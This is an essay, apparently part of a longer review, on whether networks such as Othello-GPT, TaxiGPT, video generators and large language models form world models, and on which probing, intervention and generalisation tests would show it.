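Andrew Ng argued that language models build world models and therefore understand the world to some extent. Gupta and Pruthi reject this inference. They argue that tracking objects, their states and the rules by which they change falls short of human understanding, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand things.

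They use three cases from earlier writers. Henri Poincaré observed that a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Karl Popper held that understanding Niels Bohr's model of the atom requires knowing that Bohr introduced it to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. Douglas Hofstadter described a computer made of dominoes.

Hofstadter's machine tests whether a number is prime. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so signals can travel along chains of dominoes, split, join and go round in loops. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips the first. The machine then tries possible divisors. If one divides the number exactly, a chain called the divisor stretch falls; otherwise, a different chain falls. Because 641 is prime, the divisor stretch stays standing.

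With a model that tracks every domino, we can explain why the divisor stretch stays standing only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell, nor did their neighbours. A better explanation is that 641 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime divisor no larger than its square root, which for 641 is about 25.3, and none of the primes up to that limit (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23) divides 641. This explains the result for every correctly built machine, whether it uses dominoes or transistors. It also lets us predict that the stretch will stay standing for 643, which is prime, but fall for 642, which is not.

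Gupta and Pruthi consider the objection that a world model could include "the number is prime" among its states. They answer that if researchers may add any abstract state, they can explain away every failure, and the claim that world models amount to understanding becomes impossible to refute.

Their answer is weaker against world models as researchers test for them. The formal definition requires researchers to decide in advance which simple functions may connect the world to the model, so they can't add a state afterwards to save the theory. A claim about an abstract state can also turn out to be false. Beckmann and colleagues found such a state in TaxiGPT, the direction from the taxi to its destination, which is not a property of any single street or intersection. They changed the taxi's course by altering it. Researchers could do the same with a network trained to predict the dominoes.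 They could look for activations that distinguish prime inputs from others, change them during a run, and check whether the network then predicted that the divisor stretch would fall.

Passing that test would show that the network represents whether the input is prime and uses this to predict the dominoes, but not that it could use the fact for anything else. A person who understands why the divisor stretch stayed standing can also work out that 641 dominoes can't form a complete rectangle with at least two rows and two columns.

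Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a system can represent something without having a mind or understanding language. Gupta and Pruthi's argument therefore counts against Ng's inference from world models to understanding, but not against the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board.

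## Do results from abstract targets carry over to models trained on records of the real world?

A critic might accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but deny that we can learn anything from this about networks trained on text or video. The critic must then also assume that what networks do with exactly defined objects doesn't carry over to the rest of the world. Whether that assumption is true depends on how the two kinds of target differ and which result someone hopes to carry over.

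### What an abstract target leaves out

Games and formulas usually differ in five ways from the world recorded in photographs and web pages. Each difference can make a positive result easier for a network to produce, easier for researchers to check, or both.

| Property of the abstract target | Easier to get? | Easier to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rules | Usually, because the same few rules apply in every example | Yes, because researchers can work out what should follow from any change |
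| No measurement noise | Usually, because every example is correct | Yes, because every error is the network's own |
| Few hidden variables | Yes, because the network has less to represent | Yes, because researchers know what to probe for |
| Unlimited samples | Yes, because training can cover most situations many times | Yes, because researchers can generate test cases as unusual as they like |
| Known right answer | No, if the network never receives it | Yes, because researchers can score every probe and prediction |

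The "usually" entries have exceptions. Parity has complete rules and unlimited samples, yet ordinary training fails on it. In the orbit experiments, Liu and colleagues got better predictions by adding noise to the training data.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, had trouble checking their networks' output even inside a simulator. They trained networks to continue videos of coloured balls on a plain background, and used a program to find each ball by its colour and calculate its velocity. The program's average error was 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, which are correct by definition, so a perfect network could not be expected to score better. When the scenes contained several irregular objects in similar colours, no automatic method located them reliably, and the researchers had to ask people whether the videos looked physically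 possible. Real footage adds textures and objects that bend, which make even human judgements harder.

Checking whether a network models the world is harder still with real data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The world that produced its images includes many people, their pens and the cameras that recorded the results. Researchers know that each person was trying to write one of ten digits, so they can test whether the network represents the intended digit, but not whether it models everything that produced the images.

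The objection depends on the middle column of the table, and the right-hand column is the main reason to run such experiments anyway.

### What a small experiment can prove

A single network that learned by next-token prediction and uses an internal representation of the board is enough to refute the view, held by some critics, that this training method can teach only surface statistics. This is true however artificial the game or favourable the conditions, because the claim is only that the method can produce such a representation. An abstract target also lets other researchers check the claim.

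Small experiments can also show what a result depends on, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained copies of GPT-2 to move around grids. A copy trained on random walks formed a map-like representation, and by its middle layers it no longer relied on the list of past directions. Copies trained to produce efficient routes to a goal relied on that list in every layer. The taxi networks trained on random walks and on shortest routes differed in much the same way, so the effect is not limited to Manhattan.

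A claim about a particular chatbot needs evidence from that chatbot, or a reason to think that its data and training resemble the small network's in the respects that matter. People on both sides of the debate skip this step. Quanta Magazine reports that prominent researchers took abilities such as playing Othello as a sign that language models contain a small-scale model of reality. It then argues that today's generative AI systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead. But its examples are an Othello board and Manhattan routes, and the best-known networks behind both learned from moves or turns alone. Without a reason to think a chatbot resembles Othello-GPT in the relevant respects, neither the board nor the rules of thumb found in Othello-GPT can show whether the chatbot has a world model.

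### Beakers, cities and the company that words keep

Researchers looked for such representations in text models before Othello-GPT existed. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) took two language models, BART and T5, that were already trained on large collections of ordinary text, and trained them further on short texts about changing situations. One collection, Alchemy, contained instructions people had written for pouring, mixing and draining coloured liquids. Each text began by listing what was in every beaker, and the researchers tested whether a probe could read from the activations what each beaker held after the instructions were carried out.

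The probe correctly identified the state of 75.0% of beakers for BART and 75.5% for T5. Assuming that nothing had changed would give 62.7%. Models without the training on ordinary text did no better than that, so this training had helped BART and T5 keep track of a situation. But the models represented the whole state poorly. The probe got every beaker right in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. On text adventure games, it was right for at least 95% of objects and pairs of objects, and for the whole state roughly half the time. When Li, Nye and Andreas edited the representations, the models' text changed in predictable ways.

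Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a "local" world model, because nothing shows that it explains the model's behaviour on other kinds of text. They speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. A later thesis, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), found that adding the true state to the training text made models better at both tracking beakers and predicting the next words. This suggests that the models had not already been tracking the state fully.

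The best-known study of geography is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe's R² was 0.911 on places it had not been trained on. R² was 0.835 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.359 for places within New York City.

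Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could do well even if the model had no map. If the model encodes only which country a place is in, the probe can learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. They therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5, and leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. They took this as weak evidence that the model represents space directly, and said that a static map is only an ingredient of a full world model.

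As with the colour words, the structure may come from word statistics, because towns in the same region appear in texts with the same languages, foods and institutions. Barenholtz tested this in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) with static word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec assign to words. He averaged the vectors for the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of probe. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The vectors for places further east were also closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". When he used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored about 0.9 on the same places.

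The comparison applies the idea behind the "learned" condition and shows that an R² of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. A program given only the correct country for each place, which always answers with that country's average position, scores at least 0.96. Llama-2 could therefore get most of its score from a list of each place's country. Such a list contains facts about the world, but in Andreas's scheme it is closer to a look-up table than to a map.

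Llama-2's activations also contain some finer geographic detail. Half of the predictions made from them were within 758 km of the right place, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe could still partly order places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing what the activations shared with the static vectors lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. These vectors don't account for the rest, though a better record of word associations might. Barenholtz concludes that a high probe score can't settle whether language models have world models.

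### Learning a layout from sentences

Word associations are less of a worry when researchers invent the layout. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. In a low-dimensional summary of the activations, "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" gave almost exactly the direction for "diagonally above and right". In the full activations, the sum matched that direction much less closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

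Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by adding one of them to its activations and asking it where the object was. The model output the new relation in 74.3% of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind".

This is weaker evidence than the interventions on Othello-GPT. The sentences name the relation, so the probe may be detecting a trace of the word "above", and an edit that makes the model answer "left" may only make that word more likely. In Othello-GPT, changing one disc in the internal board changes which other squares the model predicts as legal moves. A comparable test would change the cup's position in the model's internal representation from above the table to below it, then check whether the model also places a book beside the cup below the table. The study also covers only stationary objects.

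Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained a small Qwen model on sentences about an invented city 100 km across with 1,024 named places. Each sentence gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. None gave coordinates, so a probe could not find them in the wording. On the 20% of pairs kept for testing, the model's distances were wrong by 0.11% on average. A nonlinear probe then located places left out of the probe's training with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the model learned the city. The model had apparently combined many local descriptions into one layout, although Xia and colleagues did not analyse how it uses that layout to answer.

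This shows only that such learning from language is possible, and the conditions were still very favourable. Every sentence followed a template and was exactly right. The city has about 524,000 pairs of places, far more than the 1,023 well-chosen pairs needed to determine its whole layout. When the researchers trained on only 40% of the pairs, the distance error rose to 2.63%. The training also destroyed the model's general ability with language, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that has to know geography along with everything else.

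Xia and colleagues then trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes. It gave the exact shortest route between new pairs of places 83.6% of the time. But when they changed the road in one step of a route it had got right, it chose a valid road for the next step only 11.85% of the time. It recovered better at turning points that were common in the training routes. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had the same weakness, so here a result about lists of turns carried over to sentences, though both cities were simulated.

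### Maps that a language model forms but does not use

A language model often has to handle a situation it learns about only from the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can build a new map from a prompt and then use it. They assigned unrelated common words to the positions on a grid, for example 16 words on a 4-by-4 grid, and listed the words visited by a random walk on the grid. Earlier researchers had found that as such a list gets longer, a model's activations for words that are neighbours on the grid move closer together until the activations mirror the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

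The models could continue the walk if they did so immediately. They did much worse if the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although their activations during the walk mirrored the grid equally well.

In a harder test, the models had to work out a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, from examples and apply it to a new word. On the smaller grid, the open models were right at most about 40% of the time. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning a probe can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

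They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with a smaller version of each. These models, which newer ones have since surpassed, write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the layout. They also usually identified when a walk came from a grid, so the difficulty was probably in working out each word's position and using it.

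A follow-up study, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), reports that a few demonstrations can get models to use such representations, and that these demonstrations also change the representations. Lepori and colleagues had earlier had little success with solved examples at the start of their prompts. Whether a model uses a map it has formed may therefore depend on details of the prompt that nobody yet understands well.

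These experiments limit what we can infer from Othello-GPT. Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but a language model can represent a grid accurately and then fail to use that representation. One likely reason is that Othello-GPT's training corrected its moves millions of times, and each correction favoured using the board, while nothing in a language model's training rewarded using this particular grid after a delay.

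Learning from text can also affect how a model represents a target that is exactly defined. The small network that learned addition with remainders arranged numbers on clean circles. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, looked for similar structure in language models given sums and products. The models stored a good deal of information, such as which numbers divide the ones being multiplied, and sometimes reproduced part of a known mathematical space. But these representations tended to cover only a small region and were not robust. So a clean representation in a small network doesn't show that a general language model represents even the same mathematical object that way.

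### Physical laws in video

A network trained on video can predict motion accurately within the range of its training examples but poorly outside it. In the simplest experiment by Kang and colleagues, a ball moves across the screen at constant speed, and the network receives three frames and generates the rest. After training on 3 million videos, the largest network in the main comparison had a velocity error of 0.012 for balls with sizes and speeds within the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring program gives on correct videos. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Larger networks and more videos of the same kind did not reliably reduce it.

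The mistakes suggest that the networks copied similar training examples. One network had trained only on fast balls moving in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round. Another had trained on red balls and blue squares. In 1,400 tests with the colours swapped, every blue ball turned into a square and every red square into a ball. The networks did much better on unfamiliar speeds that fell within a small gap between familiar ones.

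These results fit premise 3 of the objection well. Networks trained on dense samples of a simple target scored nearly perfectly on similar cases but had not learned that a moving ball keeps its speed. The results don't establish that video models in general can't learn such laws, because each network had seen only one narrow kind of scene, however many samples it was given. In a richer simulation, Kang and colleagues chose four objects at a time from eight types, which gives 70 combinations. When they increased the combinations in training from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos for unseen combinations fell from 67% to 10%. The total number of videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

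Video generators trained on broader collections contain more physical information than their output suggests. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) ran three of them on simulated videos of a thrown ball from the study by Kang and colleagues. Linear probes recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99. But the position is visible in the frames, and the velocity follows from how the position changes between frames, so these scores alone don't show that the generators learned any mechanics.

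Such probes may also depend on the scene. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), probes that used an average over the whole scene had a median R² of 0.77 when a soda can replaced a rolling ball. The median fell to 0.10 when the camera moved and to 0.03 when the floor had a different pattern. Because they failed when only the floor changed, these probes were probably not reading the object's motion alone. Other probes in the study did better when the number of objects changed, but new viewpoints remained the hardest test.

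Judging these generators by their videos is no easier. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, point out that a video can look realistic and still show a glass shattering before anything hits it. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall either because the model represents the physics or because the text prompt described the fall.

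*Apple-π* (2026) tested video models on simulated and real-world cases, and the models did worse on the real ones. Since the same laws governed both, the study attributes the gap mainly to failures in identifying and following objects under realistic visual conditions. The models also had trouble when they had to apply one law to the result of another, such as an object's velocity after a collision.

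If that explanation is right, abstract targets leave out a large part of the problem. Othello-GPT receives each move as an exact symbol and the orbit networks receive coordinates, so neither has to find a disc or a planet in an image before predicting what will happen to it. An experiment on such a target can therefore show that a network tracks a state when given clean observations, but not that it could extract those observations from camera images.

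## What would evidence of a genuine world model have to show?

Premise 3 of the objection is that a network would be about as likely to succeed without a world model as with one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of success with a world model divided by the probability of success without one. A success is evidence that the network has a world model only if this ratio is above 1. Multiplying the odds that the network has a world model before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a success.

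Suppose a network with a model of a game passes a test with probability 0.99, and a network without one passes with probability 0.95. Someone who thinks a network is 50% likely to have the model should raise that estimate only to 51% after a pass, because the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.04. On a harder test, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05. A network with the model is more likely to fail this test than the easy one, but the ratio is 18, so a pass raises the estimate from 50% to 95%. About 70 passes on independent tests of the easy kind would provide as much evidence. Test cases from one distribution are rarely independent, because a shortcut that works on one usually works on most of the others.

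Researchers can estimate how likely a system is to pass a test if it has a world model and if it lacks one by running the test on systems known to be of each kind. But nobody can list every way to pass without a world model, and the ratio of the first probability to the second falls when someone finds a new way. One example is the list of countries that outscored Llama-2's apparent map of the world.

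Each of the following tests rules out a different way of succeeding without a world model:

1. The network does better than a baseline that lacks the model. This rules out success that comes only from an easy task.
2. No equally simple function can read the structure from the input or the output. This rules out structure that the data or the task supplied.
3. Changing the representation changes the network's behaviour as predicted. This rules out a representation that the network ignores.
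4. The network treats histories alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't. This rules out reliance on how the state came about.
5. The network gets consequences right that follow from its training data but don't appear there. This rules out memorized cases.
6. The network uses what it knows in a new task. This rules out knowledge that works for only one task.
7. New observations of the real thing correct the network. This rules out a fixed model of old records.

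### How a network can pass or fail for the wrong reason

A weak baseline makes a result look better than it is. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) trained networks to predict what an agent would see after each step in a simulated room. On steps left out of training, one kind of network picked the right view about 50% of the time, when guessing would almost never succeed. But a program that shifted the pixels of the current view and chose the closest match was right 41% to 44% of the time. A good baseline can also be hard to build. *Case Study*, an online assessment of the evidence about Othello-GPT, notes that nobody has reported how well a probe would do on a network that only memorizes sequences. Garg's comparison with a method that ignores captures partly fills that gap.

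Detkov and Thomson checked whether the views themselves were supplying the structure by replacing each one with an arbitrary number. The same kind of training then produced a score of 0%. A network that fails such a check may still have a model. Leela Chess Zero, for example, would fail because it receives the board as input, but it could have an excellent model of chess.

An intervention can fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction or the wrong strength. When Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" TaxiGPT's taxi, they tried 25 combinations of strengths for removing the old position and adding the new one, and the success rate ranged from 49% to 93%. An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, such as by only making a particular word more likely.

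Comparing histories that lead to the same state can be misleading if the histories are too alike. In Othello, two randomly chosen openings that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that recorded only which moves had occurred would appear to recognize the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore used only openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, some of which lead to different boards. The compression test can also understate what a network tracks, since TaxiGPT often failed it on long routes even though it had located both taxis correctly.

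### Consequences that were not in the training data

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how, in 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. A map would make this possible, but a list of familiar routes would not.

Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds in which they could prove what follows from the training data. Most have 1,024 numbered states and a few actions, each of which leads from any state to exactly one next state. Every world also obeys a constraint. In one world, the actions L and R undo each other, so if L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 to 2. L is otherwise a random shuffle of the states, so a state's number can't be used to predict where L leads.

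The training data omits 10% of one action's transitions. Every omitted transition must be true in all worlds that obey the constraint and agree with the training data. The network is never given the constraint, so it has to infer it from the other transitions.

They compared two ways of training on the same two-step paths. Suppose the action L leads from state 2 to state 1, and then from 1 to 0. In next-state training, the network receives the intermediate state, 1, before it predicts the final one. In what they call compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the two actions, so it has to work out the intermediate state itself. The test covers only single steps, so neither method benefits from practice on longer questions.

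Both methods fitted the training data, but only compositional training reliably produced the right consequences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on cases left out of training. The first row averages the results for three constraints: two actions undo each other, two actions can happen in either order, and one action has the same effect as doing two others in sequence.

| Setting | Next-state training | Intermediate states hidden |
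|---|---|---|
| Artificial worlds | under 1 | 96 |
| Simulated room, from images | 50–51 | 83–93 |
| Scanned real homes, from images | 13 | 66 |
| Language models trained on articles | 0 | 81 |

The results for the artificial worlds held across transformers, recurrent networks and a related design. In the world where L and R undo each other, larger networks, more states and longer training didn't help next-state training. In 64% of their errors, these networks treated two actions as if they were the same, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state.

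A simplified network shows why hiding the intermediate state helps. Let x(s) be the list of numbers that represents state s, and let the matrices L and R represent the two actions. In next-state training, the result of an action only has to produce the right answer. It doesn't have to resemble the list that represents the new state when that state is an input. In compositional training, the network applies the second action directly to the result of the first, which encourages it to use the same list in both roles. If L leads from t to s, then ideally

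L x(t) = x(s)

For every state u where the training data contain a step by L and the step back by R, it follows that R L x(u) = x(u). With enough such states, this can hold only if RL leaves every list unchanged. The missing step from s back to t then follows:

R x(s) = R L x(t) = x(t)

Compositional training did not work for every constraint. The networks scored at chance when the constraint was that repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start. For the four-step version, they still scored at chance with ten times as much training. They could learn that version if the world's other action was compatible with it, for instance if the two could happen in either order. Family relations were also difficult, because a parent's child may be a sibling of the person you started with. In an artificial family tree, accuracy was 99% when every parent had one child, but 63% when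 each had a 10% chance of a second.

In the largest visual test, a network with 174 million parameters learned from 12 scans of real homes. The agent could step in four directions and turn, so the constraints came from ordinary geometry, such as a left turn cancelling a right turn. Some networks also had to plan routes that depended on missing transitions. Across two artificial worlds, a simulated room and a scanned home, compositional training led to a shortest route 78% of the time, compared with 13% for next-state training. In the scanned home, planning with the next-state network failed to reach 40% of the goals because it relied on transitions that don't exist. A planner restricted to transitions in the training data failed on only 4%, so a bad world model can be worse for planning than a list of known transitions.

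Detkov and Thomson trained three Qwen language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on encyclopedia-style articles about renamed people. In one version of an article, Charity Hopkins's mother is Sophie Lane, "whose father was Andrew Ling". In the other, her "mother's father was Andrew Ling". When asked to name her maternal grandfather, models trained on the first wording almost never answered correctly.

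The second wording nearly states the answer, since the model only has to connect "mother's father" with "maternal grandfather". A test of unseen consequences can mislead in this way because the training data may contain the consequence in another form. Detkov and Thomson checked for this in an artificial world by removing every two-step path that led directly to a missing answer. Accuracy with compositional training fell from 92% to 50%, while accuracy with next-state training stayed at 0%. Compositional training therefore does more than exploit such paths, but the 81% figure probably overstates how well the language models infer new facts.

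The same contrast may help explain the results from games and orbits. Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT receive moves but never the board or the current intersection, so they have to track the state themselves. The orbit transformer receives a new position at every step. Detkov and Thomson did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because a four-layer transformer that received every frame of a cellular automaton usually inferred unseen rules correctly.

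### How far the inference goes

Some consequences follow directly from the training data, while others depend on facts that the network must also infer. Suppose actions F and R give the same result in either order, and the training data includes these facts: F leads from state 1 to state 0, R leads from 0 to 2, and R leads from 1 to 3. Starting at 1, F and then R ends at 2, so R and then F must end there too. Since R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2. If one of the three starting facts is missing and has to be inferred first, the conclusion takes two rounds of inference. Detkov and Thomson call the smallest number of rounds needed the proof depth.

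Accuracy fell from 95% at depth one to 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. Beyond that, the networks did no better than guessing. Training on three-step paths instead of two-step ones raised accuracy at depth two by 43 percentage points. The networks also learned shallower consequences before deeper ones. Only 3% of their correct inferences came before they had inferred the missing facts that those inferences depended on, compared with 11% in a control that kept the timing but shuffled which facts belonged together. This suggests the networks build on their own earlier inferences, though not very reliably.

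These results support premise 3 if success means fitting the data. Passing the test of unseen consequences is much stronger evidence, because a network that had memorized the transitions without learning the constraint would have about one chance in a thousand of guessing each missing answer.

### Using the model for something else

The orbit transformer failed to apply what it had learned from predicting positions to predicting forces. Even when a network scores well on a new task, it may have learned the task from the new examples alone. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to judge which colour had more discs along the edge of the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 99.6% of the time, but one without that earlier training was still right 96.7% of the time. Results also depend on the number of new examples. In the inductive bias probe, the transformer's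 score for separating different boards rose from 0.36 with 10 new examples to 0.85 with 500, while its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the game of Nim. An agent first explores a world without a goal and can reset it at any time. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a chosen arrangement.

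People did better than five language models from 2025 on all three kinds of task. The comparison favoured people, because the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. But people also explored differently. They often reset a world and repeated similar actions, as an experimenter might, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

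### Correction by the thing itself

Warrier and colleagues also found that the language models often kept using a rule they had learned during exploration even after recognizing that new observations contradicted it. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar tendency to settle on a first idea and struggle to revise it.

Newer systems are much better at learning unfamiliar worlds by acting in them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no stated rules or goal, so a player has to form hypotheses and revise them. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. The best verified score for a frontier model on the benchmark's semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra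 on ARC-AGI-3*). By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special adapter from its provider (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 scored higher when the software kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and revise it. That system clearly has a world model, because anyone can read the program, but much of the model is outside the neural network. *EvoBelief* (2026) likewise leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and stores revised beliefs about an environment separately. Passing a test of correction can therefore show that the whole system has a world model without showing that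 the network does.

To show that a network models the physical world, researchers would have to correct it with data from the physical world. If a street in Manhattan closed, they could train TaxiGPT further on a few real rides that avoid it, then check whether the network also avoided the street on routes to other destinations. If it changed only the routes in the new examples, it would have memorized the detours without correcting its map.

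### The tests applied to four cases

In the table, "untested" means the main studies of a system don't report the test. The last column combines results from several language models because no single model has been tested on the whole list.

| Test | Othello-GPT | Orbit transformer | TaxiGPT | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats a baseline | Yes, the board is much easier to read than in an untrained network | Yes against "no movement"; untested against a fitted ellipse | Yes, it identifies exact intersections, not just sets of legal turns | Mixed; a list of countries beats the probe for world coordinates |
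| Not in input or output | Input: yes for captures; output: untested | Untested; the input gives positions directly | Untested on the raw list of turns | Partly; word statistics explain much of the map |
| Causal use | Yes | Untested | Yes for position; unclear for streets | Mixed; models often ignore maps they form from a prompt |
| Same state, same treatment | Yes for the version trained on random games | Untested on its original task; poor after retraining | Mixed; much better on short routes | Poor for GPT-4 on seating puzzles |
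| Unseen consequences | Partly; it handles edited boards that no game can reach | Good for new solar systems; untested after a disturbance | Untested with streets left out of training | 81% or 0% on grandparents, depending on the wording in training |
| New task | Mixed in a similar network; untested on a larger board | Failed on forces | Untested | Poor on forces in a small 2025 test |
| Correction by new observations | Untested | Untested | Untested | Strong in unfamiliar games by late 2026, with suitable software |

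### Is the full list too strict?

Most people would fail some of these tests too. Someone who knows all their relatives may still need pencil and paper to work out who is their second cousin once removed. We would conclude that they can't work through many steps in their head, not that they have no model of their family. Detkov and Thomson's networks also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so the fall in accuracy with proof depth doesn't show what a language model could derive if it had the facts in its context and could reason in steps.

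Requiring a perfect score would also exclude the approximate, partial and local models that Li and colleagues allow for. They think many networks may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

Requiring a match with one particular model can also be too strict. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes language models that wrote explicit models of games. Of the 134 game models that passed basic validity checks, only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference model, and the mismatches came mostly from added structure. When five language models all departed from the reference on the same game, the study's explanation is that the game probably allows several reasonable descriptions.

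The full list is therefore too demanding as a definition, but each test is reasonable for the claim it bears on. To say that Othello-GPT represents the board, researchers need a good baseline, evidence that the board wasn't already easy to read from the moves, and interventions. To say that a network knows how a world changes, they also need to test consequences that its training data left out. Andrew Ng's claim that language models figure out what the world is really like is stronger still and requires evidence that observations of the world can correct the models.
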